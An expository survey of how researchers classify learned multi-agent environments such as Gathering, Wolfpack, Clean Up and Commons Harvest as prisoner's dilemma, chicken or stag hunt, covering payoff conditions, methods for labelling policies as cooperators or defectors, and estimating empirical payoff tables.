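# Classifying learned multi-agent environments as prisoner's dilemma, chicken or stag hunt

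## Social dilemmas, learned policies and the test environments

A social dilemma is a situation in which everyone does better when all cooperate than when nobody does, but each participant has some reason not to cooperate. In overfishing, for example, restraint preserves the stock for the whole fleet, but each boat still gains by taking more. Game theorists usually represent such situations as small tables of payoffs, where each player chooses once whether to cooperate or defect. The best-known are the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and stag hunt. They differ in why a player would defect, and therefore in which outcomes are stable.

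Since the late 2010s, AI researchers have also studied social dilemmas in simulated worlds, where agents move on a grid, collect food, help or obstruct one another, and learn from rewards how to behave. These worlds have no payoff table. The designer sets rules such as how fast apples grow or how far a beam reaches, and nobody can tell from those rules which dilemma the agents face, or whether they face one. To find out, researchers sort trained agents into cooperators and defectors, let them play in every combination, average what each earns, and compare the averages with the payoff tables of known dilemmas.

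### Payoffs in a two-player dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is usually told as a story about two suspects in separate cells. In the version in DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, each may testify against the other. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two. Testifying shortens a suspect's sentence by a year whatever the other does, so two suspects who reason this way both testify, and each serves a year longer than if both had stayed silent.

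Silence is the cooperative move here and testimony is defection. Four letters stand for the payoffs to the player who picks the row:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R (reward) | S (sucker) |
| **Defect** | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count such a game as a social dilemma when four conditions hold:

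1. R > P: both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. R > S: a cooperator prefers a cooperating partner to a defecting one.
3. 2R > T + S: steady cooperation pays more than taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both: a player has some reason to defect.

The third condition rules out a form of collusion in repeated play. If T is very large, two players who meet repeatedly could agree to take turns defecting, and both would earn more than by always cooperating. Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024) explain in *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas* that the condition entered the literature on the prisoner's dilemma for this reason. Not every definition includes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) starts from the ordering T > R > P > S alone and treats a slightly weaker form, R ≥ (T + S)/2, as optional.

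The fourth condition does the sorting. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, use the name greed for T − R, the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and fear for P − S, the loss from cooperating with a defector. Both are differences between payoffs and nothing more. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* makes the same reservation explicitly: the terms refer to no thought or emotion in the player. A game with greed and fear is a prisoner's dilemma, a game with greed only is chicken, and a game with fear only is a stag hunt. These are the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues print for each:

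| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Both defect |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 | One defects, the other cooperates |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | Both cooperate, or both defect |

A pure equilibrium is a pair of moves from which neither player gains by switching alone. The last column follows from the two before it, because the sign of greed determines the best reply to a cooperator and the sign of fear determines the best reply to a defector. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is the best reply to both, so only mutual defection is stable. In chicken, also known as snowdrift or hawk-dove, two tough players get the worst outcome. The best reply is to do the opposite of the other player, so the stable pairs are those in which one player is tough and the other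 yields. In the stag hunt, also known as the assurance game, catching a stag takes two players, but either can catch a hare alone. The best reply is to do what the other player does, so both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are stable.

Definitions of a social dilemma differ on whether T must exceed P. Fatima and colleagues, who find exactly three classes of symmetric two-player dilemma, require this because they stipulate that a player always be better off with a cooperating partner, even when defecting. The four conditions of Leibo and colleagues do not include this requirement, so a game with fear and no greed counts as a stag hunt whenever T is below R, even if T is also below P.

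### Markov games, policies and returns

The simulated worlds are Markov games, which run through a sequence of states. At every time step, each agent observes part of the current state and picks an action. The agents' joint action, together with chance, determines the next state, and each agent receives its own reward. A payoff table is a Markov game with only one state, in which each agent acts once.

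An agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that takes what the agent observes and gives a probability for each available action. In this literature the policy is nearly always a neural network. An agent's return is the total reward it collects over an episode, which runs from the start of a game to its reset. Training usually aims to maximize the discounted return instead, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. Leibo and colleagues set γ to 0.99 by default, so a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

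Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. Leibo and colleagues' agents use a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much discounted reward will follow each available action. After the agent acts, the estimate for that action moves towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. At first the agent acts entirely at random to explore. The share of random actions then falls steadily to one in ten, and the rest of the time the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

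When several agents learn in the same world, the standard simplification is independent learning, in which each agent runs its own learning algorithm and treats the others as part of the environment. It does not model the others' goals or how its own behaviour will change theirs. Because the others are also learning, the environment changes over time from each agent's point of view, which breaks an assumption behind single-agent algorithms. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) acknowledge this in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, but accept it because they want to describe what self-interested learners end up doing rather than what they ought to do.

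The experimenter chooses whether agents are trained to be self-interested. In *SocialJax*, a suite of fast environments for such experiments, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) train agents either on individual reward, where each agent learns from what it earned itself, or on common reward, where all agents learn from a single shared signal. Common reward removes the conflict of interest during training without changing the rules of the environment.

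### Cooperation as a property of policies

Suppose two agents gather apples, and either can fire a beam that puts the other out of play for a while. Walking towards an apple is neither cooperation nor defection, since peaceful and aggressive agents both do it. Even a single shot is weak evidence of defection, because a learner that still explores at random sometimes fires by chance. An agent is a defector if it shows a pattern over hundreds of steps of seeking out its rival, aiming, firing, and using the time alone to eat. Leibo and colleagues conclude that "cooperate" and "defect" apply to policies and not to elementary actions.

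A payoff table cannot represent how hard each strategy is to learn. An agent must learn how to carry out a strategy as well as which one to choose, and one strategy may be much harder to carry out than another. For example, hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples. A payoff table also cannot represent the timing of the choices, which are not truly simultaneous. An agent sees only part of the map, but it can see what the other is starting to do and respond before the episode ends.

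Cooperativeness also comes in degrees. One policy might fire the beam once in a thousand steps, another once in fifty, and a third at every opportunity, with no natural boundary between them. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) create a range of policies by mixing two trained ones, one cooperative and one defecting. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how much each contributes to the probability of every action. The weight only ranks the mixed policies. A policy with weight 0.6 is more cooperative than one with weight 0.3, but Wang and colleagues warn against calling it twice as cooperative. To sort policies into cooperators and defectors, researchers have to set thresholds on some measured quantity, such as the firing rate, and policies between the thresholds may belong to neither group.

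### Empirical games

Empirical game-theoretic analysis, a method older than deep reinforcement learning, turns trained policies back into a payoff table. Analysts treat the choice of a whole policy as one move and run the simulation to estimate the payoff of each combination of policies. The resulting table is called an empirical game, and the environment it summarises is the underlying game. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, trace the first explicit example to a 2001 dissertation by William Walsh, who simulated bidding strategies in a supply-chain auction and then looked for equilibria among them. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) describes the moves of an empirical game as styles of play, which is a fair description of what "cooperate" and "defect" become. The table is a simplified model. It covers only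 the policies chosen for comparison, it omits the order of events within an episode, and its entries carry sampling error because they are averages over a finite number of noisy runs.

Leibo and colleagues define a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game together with a set of cooperating policies and a separate set of defecting policies. R is the payoff a cooperating policy can expect, from a given starting state, against another cooperating policy, and S is its expected payoff against a defecting one. T and P are a defecting policy's expected payoffs against a cooperating policy and another defecting policy, respectively. The game qualifies as a dilemma if these four payoffs satisfy the dilemma conditions for at least one starting state. The same rules could therefore produce a different payoff table, and possibly no dilemma, with different policies in the two sets. For larger groups,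 a two-by-two table is not enough, so researchers plot the payoffs against the number of cooperators in a Schelling diagram.

### The four environments

Most of the evidence comes from a few grid worlds. Leibo and colleagues introduced Gathering and Wolfpack, which each have two learning agents. Commons Harvest and Clean Up are for larger groups and exist in several versions.

In **Gathering**, two agents collect apples on a shared map. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and reappears a fixed number of steps after an agent takes it. An agent can step in four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits tag the target, which then leaves the game for a fixed number of steps. Tagging earns no reward, so an agent's only motive for it is to have the apples to itself for a while. The experimenter sets how long apples take to return, which determines how scarce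 they are, and how long a tagged agent stays out, which determines how much a successful attack is worth. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

**Wolfpack.** Two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a certain distance, the capture radius, receives a reward. Each wolf gets more when both are within the radius than a wolf gets for capturing alone. The rationale is that a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers, while two can guard it. The wolves can cooperate by finding each other first and hunting side by side, or one can locate the prey and wait for its partner before closing in. Experimenters can adjust the capture radius and the size of the joint reward relative to the lone one.

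**Commons Harvest.** Apples are again worth 1 each, but they grow back only near other apples. They grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch stripped bare stays that way until the episode ends. Perolat and colleagues introduced this game for learning agents, adapting it from experiments with human participants. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which describes a widely used collection of test environments, explains that an agent alone on the map has no reason to take the last apple in a patch, except near the end of the episode. When several agents share the map, each has a reason to eat that apple before another does.

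The regrowth rule varies between versions, and the differences are large. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, use faster rates than Melting Pot, whose rates Guo and colleagues keep in SocialJax. Both count the apples within a radius of two squares:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step, Hughes and colleagues | Chance of regrowth per step, Guo and colleagues |
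|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 0.025 |

At the slower rates, an apple takes 40 steps on average to return when it has three neighbouring apples, 200 when it has two and 1,000 when it has one.

**Clean Up.** Apples grow in an orchard, but only while a river elsewhere on the map is clean enough. The growth rate falls linearly to zero as waste builds up in the river. In the version of Hughes and colleagues, and in the one used in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), growth stops once waste covers 40% of the river. Any agent can remove waste but earns no reward for it. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that cleaning also means giving up apples, because the cleaning action works only at short range and an agent has to leave the orchard to use it. Each agent would rather pick apples while another cleans,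 but if nobody cleans, the apples soon run out.

Hughes and colleagues classify the last two games as different kinds of social dilemma. Clean Up is a public goods dilemma, in which an individual makes a personal sacrifice to provide something that everyone shares. Commons Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which an individual benefits by using up something that everyone shares. Cooperation therefore requires action in Clean Up and restraint in Commons Harvest.

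Versions also differ in how agents can hurt one another and in how an episode begins. In the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, a beam removes its target for 25 steps, so the target loses only the apples it would have picked in that time. Hughes and colleagues use a fining beam in both games. It subtracts 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the target's, and both amounts count toward the returns used to build a payoff table or diagram. Their Clean Up starts with the river too dirty for apples to grow, so no agent earns anything until someone cleans, whereas in the version of Guo and colleagues the river stays clean for the first 50 steps. Two studies of "Clean Up" may therefore have measured payoffs in rather different games.

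Both games remain in use. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives them to language models with some of the rules hidden. In its version of Clean Up, waste comes in 15 kinds and the agents must discover which ordered pairs of tools clear it. In its version of Commons Harvest, an apple's colour and ripeness determine its reward and how fast its replacement grows.

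## Deciding which trained policies are cooperators and which are defectors

To fill in a payoff table for Gathering or Clean Up, researchers need a set of cooperating policies and a set of defecting ones. They have to sort the policies themselves, because training produces unlabelled neural networks and nothing in a network's weights marks it as peaceful or aggressive. R, S, T and P are averages over the policies in the two sets, so how researchers choose the sets can affect which dilemma they find.

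Researchers have used six methods to obtain cooperators and defectors: measuring behaviour and setting cut-offs, training agents under conditions that favour one behaviour, changing the reward, restricting what agents can do, instructing a language model to play a role, and clustering recordings of play. A payoff table records what each behaviour earns against the other, so a researcher may produce the behaviour by any means, including compulsion, and a cooperator need not have come to cooperate out of self-interest. However, the policies in one set need to actually cooperate, those in the other need to actually defect, and both kinds need to play competently.

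### Cut-offs on measured behaviour

Leibo and colleagues formally define cooperators and defectors using thresholds on a behaviour metric. The metric assigns each policy a number, such as its level of aggressiveness α, and the researcher picks two thresholds, α_c and α_d. A policy is a cooperator if its α is below α_c and a defector if its α is above α_d. If α_c is lower than α_d, the policies in between belong to neither set. With a single threshold, one policy could be classified as a cooperator and an almost identical one as a defector.

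In Gathering, the metric is the beam-use rate, which is the number of times an agent fires divided by the time both agents are in play. A raw count would understate the aggression of an agent that tags its rival quickly, because it has nobody to shoot at until the rival returns.

Leibo and colleagues measure cooperation in Wolfpack by the average number of wolves per capture, which lies between one and two. Wolves score high whether they meet first or wait at the prey for a partner. If these two strategies earn different amounts, or if a wolf using one hunts badly with a wolf using the other, the payoff for "cooperation" averages the results of different strategies. The score also depends on the capture radius. A wider radius makes it more likely that the second wolf is inside by accident, so the score can rise even if the wolves move as before.

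Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues (2020), in *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management*, give explicit cut-offs. Four agents each control a valve on a pipe from a shared water plant. An open valve lets through 0.025 units of water per step, and each agent's reward is the water it delivers. The plant refills at a constant rate, and the episode ends if it runs dry. Restraint is the percentage of time an agent keeps its valve closed. At a refill rate of 0.055 units per step, they labelled policies with less than 25% restraint as defecting and policies with more than 35% as cooperating, and left those in between unlabelled.

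These cut-offs separate more restrained policies from less restrained ones, but a group of policies just above the cooperation threshold would still exhaust the water supply. Four valves that are each closed 35% of the time let out 0.065 units per step on average, which is more than flows in. The plant starts with 0.5 units and would be empty after about 50 steps, but Pretorius and colleagues measured payoffs over 100-step episodes. For the water to last all 100 steps, the valves would have to be closed about 40% of the time.

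More restraint does not always mean more cooperation. When water was scarce, agents that could message each other kept their valves closed less than most of the others did. Pretorius and colleagues suggest that these agents may have coordinated better, which let them draw closer to the limit without emptying the plant. If that is right, a metric that treats restraint as cooperation ranks a well-coordinated group below a poorly coordinated one that leaves usable water in the tank.

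The cooperation measure for Commons Harvest in SocialJax fails more clearly. Guo and colleagues count the apples left on the map, reasoning that a sustainable group preserves its stock. They trained some agents with a method based on social value orientation, which reduces an agent's reward when the split between its own earnings and the others' average earnings departs from a target. At the altruistic extreme, the target gives everything to the others, so an agent has a reason to leave apples for them. On the open map, these agents left an average of 37.7 apples, compared with 23.7 for agents trained on common reward, but their return was only 255, compared with 420. They had left apples that the group could have harvested without harm.

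Guo and colleagues add that in extreme cases agents may collect no apples at all, which keeps the metric high throughout. An agent that has learned nothing and stands in a corner therefore appears to be cooperating. The metric also describes the map as a whole, so it can be used to compare groups trained in different ways, but not to identify which of seven agents spared the apples or which member of a mixed group is defecting.

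Metrics that count helpful acts may also fail to distinguish free-riding from division of labour. In OpenSocialJax, Guo and colleagues count the waste tiles that each language-model agent clears from the river. They use each agent's share sᵢ of the total to compute an effective number of cleaners, 1/Σsᵢ², which is 5 when five agents clean equally and 1 when one agent does all the work. For nearly every model, this number fell as the agents played the same map repeatedly. The drop could mean that some agents had begun to free-ride, or that the team had divided its labour sensibly.

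To distinguish specialisation from free-riding, Guo and colleagues also looked at total cleaning. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and of Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning at a high level and their returns held or rose, which fits specialisation. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna and two other models cleaned less in later rounds and earned less, which fits free-riding. The tile count also omits some cleaning work. Dark waste has to be lightened twice before anyone can clear it, and the count credits only the agent that clears it, so an agent that spends the whole round lightening waste for others scores zero.

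### Training conditions

Leibo and colleagues define the two sets by thresholds, but when they estimated payoffs, they sorted policies by the environment in which they were trained. In Gathering, cooperators came from environments with plentiful apples and short absences for tagged agents, and defectors from environments with scarce apples and long absences. In Wolfpack, cooperators came from environments with a wide capture radius and a large bonus for joint captures, and defectors from environments where both were small. The behaviour metric supported this choice, since after 40 million steps of training, agents fired far more in the harsher Gathering environments.

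With this method, the researcher doesn't have to choose a numerical cut-off, and both sets contain behaviour that self-interested agents learn in at least one environment. But the researcher then has to use the policies outside the environments they were trained in. Leibo and colleagues used the same two sets at every combination of apple supply and absence length they tested, so many policies played under conditions that were not part of their training.

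A policy's label may change when the policy is moved to a different environment from the one it was trained in. In the water-management experiment, abundance produces the defectors, which is the opposite of Gathering. Pretorius and colleagues trained agents at seven refill rates between 0.03 and 0.1 units per step. At 0.1, the plant gains exactly as much water as four open valves let out, so an agent that never closes its valve takes nothing from anyone, and closing it would only waste water. The same policy becomes a defector in a plant that refills at 0.055, because the same behaviour is no longer harmless there.

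The Gathering cooperators were also trained in an undemanding environment, one where apples are very abundant. Leibo and colleagues explain that apples there reappear faster than an agent can collect them, so agents have no motive to attack. When one of these agents is placed where apples are scarce, its payoff is what an agent earns by ignoring its rival. An agent that had learned to share scarce apples efficiently might earn more.

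Harsh conditions do not reliably produce the intended behaviour either, so a researcher may define cooperators and then find almost none. Scarcity increased restraint up to a point, as Pretorius and colleagues expected, but for three of their seven learning algorithms, restraint dropped markedly when the refill rate fell from 0.042 to 0.03, because the agents failed to learn to wait. When agents cared only about their own reward, these three algorithms never produced a group in which all four agents qualified as cooperators. In a few other cases, the payoff estimates rested on very little variety, sometimes on an effective sample of one.

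### Common and individual reward

In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues train cooperators on common reward and defectors on individual reward, without changing the environment. They use this method in nine environments whose rules have little in common, and they don't have to decide what counts as a cooperative act in each one.

They also report a behaviour metric for each environment, which can be used to check how far apart the two sets of policies are. The table lists four of these metrics. In Coop Mining, agents can dig iron alone for a small reward or gold together for a larger one. In Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, agents gather tokens marked "cooperate" or "defect", and when two agents meet, the mix of tokens each holds determines their payoffs.

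| Environment | What the metric counts | Individual reward | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest, open map | Apples left on the map | 0.9 | 23.7 |
| Clean Up | Waste tiles cleaned | 9.3 | 109.5 |
| Coop Mining | Gold mined | 298 | 522 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | "Cooperate" tokens collected | 58.7 | 73.7 |

The two kinds of training produce very different behaviour in Commons Harvest and Clean Up. In Coop Mining, however, the supposed defectors mine more than half as much gold as the cooperators, and in the Arena they collect four-fifths as many "cooperate" tokens. These are totals, so they also depend on how active the agents are. Still, a payoff comparison in the Arena compares two fairly similar ways of playing, even though the policies are labelled cooperators and defectors just as they are in Clean Up.

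Training with a common reward can also fail to teach every agent to cooperate. Because all agents receive the same signal, each has difficulty learning which of its own actions helped, which is known as the credit assignment problem. This can lead to the lazy agent problem, in which an agent does little and still receives full reward for the work of others. A team trained this way may contain an agent that never cleans. If the researcher picks cooperators from that team at random, this agent can end up in the cooperating set and then behave like a defector in every match.

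The returns in Clean Up suggest that this is a practical concern. Guo and colleagues also trained agents that exchange part of their rewards, so that a co-player's apple is worth a fixed fraction of one's own. Agents earned nothing with individual reward, 1,780 when a co-player's apple counted half as much as their own, and only 970 with full common reward. The common-reward agents, which supply the cooperating set, are therefore well short of the best cooperators that the same algorithm can produce. Better cooperators would probably raise R and could also change S and T.

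Common-reward training also makes it easier to satisfy one of the dilemma conditions, that mutual cooperation gives a higher return than mutual defection. It selects policies for their high total return when they play together, so the condition should hold if training works. When it holds, it confirms that self-interested learners miss a better outcome. Greed and fear depend on the returns when a cooperator plays a defector, and common-reward training does not optimise for those.

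### Restricting what agents can do

Hughes and colleagues control behavior more directly, by changing the environment so that some agents can only act in the desired way. In Clean Up, they remove some agents' ability to clean, which makes those agents free-riders. In Commons Harvest, they make some agents cooperators by preventing them from gathering apples in sparse areas, where each apple taken does the most damage to regrowth. The unrestricted agents there are free to defect.

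Removing an agent's ability to clean guarantees that it will defect in Clean Up, however long it trains and whoever its partners are, but an agent that can clean may still prefer to pick apples. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave the agents that could clean a small additional reward for the group's success, so the cooperators were produced by changing the reward and only the defectors by restricting actions.

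This method requires the researcher to know beforehand which act separates cooperation from defection. That is easy in Clean Up and Commons Harvest, which researchers designed around one such act, but much harder in an unfamiliar environment. The researcher can also reintroduce a cut-off without noticing, for example by deciding how few neighbouring apples make an area sparse.

Agents can still do anything the restriction doesn't cover, including use the fining beam. An agent that leaves sparse patches alone can still fine everyone who comes near it, and an agent that cannot clean can still choose not to fine anyone. If we classified agents by the restriction alone, we would call the first a cooperator and the second a defector.

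Restrictions also change what an agent practises. A Clean Up agent without a cleaning action spends all its training collecting apples, while its partners divide their time between collecting and cleaning. Part of any difference in their returns could come from that extra practice. An agent that could never take a sparse apple also has no chance to learn to leave one alone, which is a problem if the researcher lifts the restriction before measuring payoffs.

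### Instructing a language model

Language models can act as either kind of agent without any training. In OpenSocialJax, Guo and colleagues use GPT-6-Luna for all five agents and add one paragraph to each agent's instructions. A cooperator is told that it cares about the whole group and is willing to give up some of its own apples and spend time on work that helps everyone. A defector is told that it cares only about its own score and that what the others eat does not matter. The rest of the instructions are identical, the game rewards every agent individually in both cases, and no agent learns the others' roles.

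Guo and colleagues ran every mix from zero to five cooperators, with three runs per mix. In each run, the agents played the same map five times and kept their roles, which were reassigned between runs. This design has an advantage over trained networks because the cooperators and defectors have exactly the same abilities. If one group earns more, the difference comes from the instruction and how the model interprets it, not from unequal training.

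However, the instruction describes a motive, which does not determine behaviour. The defector's paragraph does not forbid cleaning. A purely selfish agent may reasonably decide to clean if no other agent does, because otherwise it would have no apples to eat. The researcher would then record its return as a defector's, even though every other method counts cleaning as cooperation in this game.

Agents given the same instruction can behave very differently, as Guo and colleagues' main experiments show. No agent had an assigned role, and each read that only the apples it ate itself counted towards its score. In one team of five copies of GPT-6-Luna, an agent noted after the second round that it had eaten 39 apples without firing its tool or entering the river. Another had cleared 49 waste cells in that round, spent 114 steps in or beside the river, and eaten nothing. Judged by conduct, the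 first would be a defector and the second a cooperator, although both were the same model with the same stated objective.

### Clustering recorded play

All the methods so far depend on a person's idea of what cooperation looks like, or of which training will produce it. *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) introduces GameDistill, an algorithm designed to extract cooperation and defection automatically. The paper tests it in the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move on a three-by-three grid that holds one red or blue coin. An agent earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Cooperation means taking only coins of one's own colour.

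GameDistill works in four steps:

1. Two agents with random, untrained networks play each other. Whenever one of them receives a reward, the program stores the last three states that led up to it.
2. A neural network learns to predict, from each stored sequence, both agents' rewards and the colour of the coin. In doing so it comes to represent each sequence as a list of 100 numbers, in which sequences with similar outcomes lie close together.
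3. A clustering algorithm divides these representations into two groups.
4. For each group, a further network learns to predict the next action from the current state. Badjatiya and colleagues call the two resulting policies oracles.

To find out what the oracles had learned, the researchers put a red agent alone on the grid and made it follow each oracle in turn. It picked up 8.4% of the blue coins with one oracle and 99.4% with the other, so the algorithm had found a cooperating policy and a defecting one. The gap between them is wider than in most of the examples above.

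GameDistill needs less human judgement than the other methods, but it still needs some. Badjatiya and colleagues fixed the number of clusters at two and chose what the network should predict. In the Coin Game, those targets nearly reveal the answer, because a coin's colour and the two rewards together show whether one player has just harmed the other. The clusters are also unlabelled, so someone has to watch the oracles play to see which one cooperates. This test shows only how each oracle treats coins when no rival is present, so it provides limited evidence about a social behaviour.

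The method would be hard to apply to the environments that matter most here. In the Coin Game, a single pick-up is already cooperative or harmful, and random agents constantly perform both kinds. In Clean Up, cleaning earns nothing, so it does not trigger the recording of a sequence. The stored clips would show agents eating apples long after the cleaning that made those apples possible. Tagging a rival in Gathering also earns nothing, so it would not trigger a recording either. Restraint in Commons Harvest would be even harder to capture, because it is the absence of an action. To capture these behaviours, a clustering method would need much longer stretches of play by agents that have already learned something.

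### Gaps, changes of setting and incompetence

All of these methods leave out some policies, although only the threshold method has an explicit gap between cooperators and defectors. Leibo and colleagues took their cooperators and defectors from policies trained in the most extreme environments and left out those trained in intermediate ones. SocialJax takes cooperators from agents trained with full common reward and defectors from agents trained with purely individual reward, and leaves out agents that exchange part of their rewards.

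The omitted agents would be hard to classify. On the open Commons Harvest map, agents that valued a co-player's apple at a quarter of their own had a return of 70, about the same as the 67 for purely self-interested agents. The return rose to 283 at a weight of one half and 420 at full common reward. In Coop Mining, agents with a weight of one quarter already performed as well as those trained on common reward. These agents perform like defectors in Commons Harvest and like cooperators in Coop Mining, so no single cut-off on the weight would classify agents correctly in both games.

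Excluding policies that fall between the two thresholds separates cooperators from defectors more clearly, but the payoffs then describe a choice between two extremes. A learning agent may also be able to make smaller changes, such as firing slightly more often or closing its valve slightly less, and these may not change its reward in the same direction as switching between the extremes. Moving the thresholds further apart therefore makes the labels more reliable but the choice less like the one the agent faces.

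A policy's label can also depend on which agents it plays with. In OpenSocialJax's version of Commons Harvest, Claude Opus 5.5 left apples to regrow when it played with copies of itself, and its orchards lasted much longer than those of other models. When it played among four agents run by other models, it stopped doing so and wrote in one of its notes, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast." In OpenSocialJax's version of Clean Up, the same model kept cleaning even when others did not. A researcher would therefore have to change its label between teams in Commons Harvest, but not in Clean Up. Trained networks that no longer learn during matches cannot revise their habits in this way, but they can still respond to what they see, and a policy that has only met cooperators may behave unexpectedly when it meets a defector.

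Incompetence is the most troublesome of these problems, because an incompetent agent can satisfy every formal requirement. In Gathering, defection is harder to learn because the agent must aim its beam. In Wolfpack, as Leibo and colleagues point out, cooperation is harder because the wolves have to coordinate. An agent may therefore fire rarely because it never mastered the beam, and a wolf may often capture prey alone because it hasn't learned to hunt with others, even though it would gain by doing so. Payoffs from such policies partly measure skill. If the Wolfpack cooperators hunt well and the defectors hunt poorly, the difference in their returns is weak evidence about the incentive to defect.

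Skill can also distort trends over time. Of the eight models in OpenSocialJax, only the small Qwen3.5-4B showed a growing number of effective cleaners. Its teams needed 324 steps to clear their first waste cell in the first round and an average of 63 in later rounds. Guo and colleagues attribute the rise to late mastery of the tools, so the agents had become better at cleaning rather than more public-spirited.

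Checking the return alongside the metric helps identify some of these cases. Agents that leave many apples are probably restrained if they earn well as a group, and probably idle or overcautious if they earn little, like the altruistic agents in SocialJax. But a capable cooperator among defectors also earns little, so the comparison is most informative in groups where all the agents have the same label.

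The table sets out the main assumption behind each method and the way in which it most often fails.

| Method | Example | Main assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs on a behaviour metric | Valve closed less than 25% or more than 35% of the time | The metric tracks cooperation rather than skill or activity | Idle agents score as restrained, and policies in the gap get no label |
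| Training conditions | Plentiful or scarce apples in Gathering | Behaviour keeps its meaning in a new environment | A habit that was harmless in training does damage elsewhere |
| Reward | Common or individual reward in SocialJax | Common reward teaches every agent to contribute | Lazy agents enter the cooperating set, or the two sets behave alike |
| Restricted actions | No cleaning in Clean Up, no sparse apples in Commons Harvest | The researcher knows which act separates the two behaviours | Agents still differ in acts that remain free, such as fining |
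| Role instructions | Group-minded or selfish GPT-6-Luna agents | The stated motive leads to the expected conduct | A selfish agent cleans because it wants apples |
| Clustering | GameDistill in the Coin Game | Short clips before a reward fall into two kinds, one cooperative | The clips miss acts that earn no immediate reward |

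## Estimating a two-player payoff matrix and naming the game

Once researchers have a set of cooperators and a set of defectors, they can estimate R, S, T and P from matches between the policies and then use two subtractions to identify the game.

### From matches to a payoff table

Leibo and colleagues built a separate table for each setting of the environment, such as each combination of apple supply and absence length in Gathering. For a single setting, the steps are:

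1. Draw a cooperating and a defecting policy for player 1, and another of each for player 2.
2. Play one episode of each pairing: both cooperate, only player 1 cooperates, only player 2 cooperates, and both defect.
3. Record what each player earned in the cell for that pairing.
4. Repeat with new draws until the averages in all four cells settle.
5. Read off R, S, T and P. A mixed match supplies two of them, S for the cooperator and T for the defector.
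6. Check the conditions for a social dilemma: R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and at least one of greed and fear.
7. Calculate fear, P − S, and greed, T − R, and plot the game as a point with these coordinates.

Returns vary because chance events make the same pair of policies earn different amounts in different episodes, and because policies with the same label play differently. Running more episodes between the same two policies averages out only the first kind of variation, so drawing new policies matters too. If a researcher has trained only two cooperators, the average returns may converge to values that a third cooperator would have changed.

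The estimated payoffs also depend on whether returns are discounted. The formal definition of a sequential social dilemma discounts later rewards, as the agents' training does, but a plain average of episode totals does not. A policy that strips an orchard early may therefore have a higher discounted payoff than one that harvests steadily, even if it collects fewer apples in total.

### The fear and greed plane

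Leibo and colleagues plot games with fear on the horizontal axis and greed on the vertical axis. Prisoner's dilemmas, which have both motives, fall in the upper right quadrant, games of chicken in the upper left, and stag hunts in the lower right. In Gathering, greed means that an agent earns more by shooting at a peaceful rival than by leaving it alone, and fear means that an agent earns more by shooting back at an aggressive rival than by staying peaceful.

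In the lower-left quadrant, neither motive is present. Cooperating is the best reply whether the other player cooperates or defects, so there is no dilemma. *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* (Ito and Tanimoto, 2018) labels this quadrant "Trivial".

Points in the other three quadrants can also fail to be dilemmas, because neither axis measures the difference between R and P. Suppose R is 1, S is 0, T is 2 and P is 3. Greed is 1 and fear is 3, so the point lies in the prisoner's dilemma quadrant. But mutual defection gives each player the highest payoff in the table, so what each player prefers is also best for both. Leibo and colleagues therefore mark such points separately on their plots, where prisoner's dilemmas dominate in Gathering and all three types appear in Wolfpack.

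The procedure can also find that a game is not a social dilemma. Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, adapted it to 7,636 lane changes in driving data from the robotaxi company Waymo. They clustered drivers into cooperating and defecting groups using measurements such as how long the manoeuvre took, and estimated payoffs from observed driving instead of simulated matches. The payoffs formed a social dilemma in only about 4% of cases for the car changing lanes and 11% for the car behind it in the new lane. Most of these dilemmas were stag hunts or prisoner's dilemmas.

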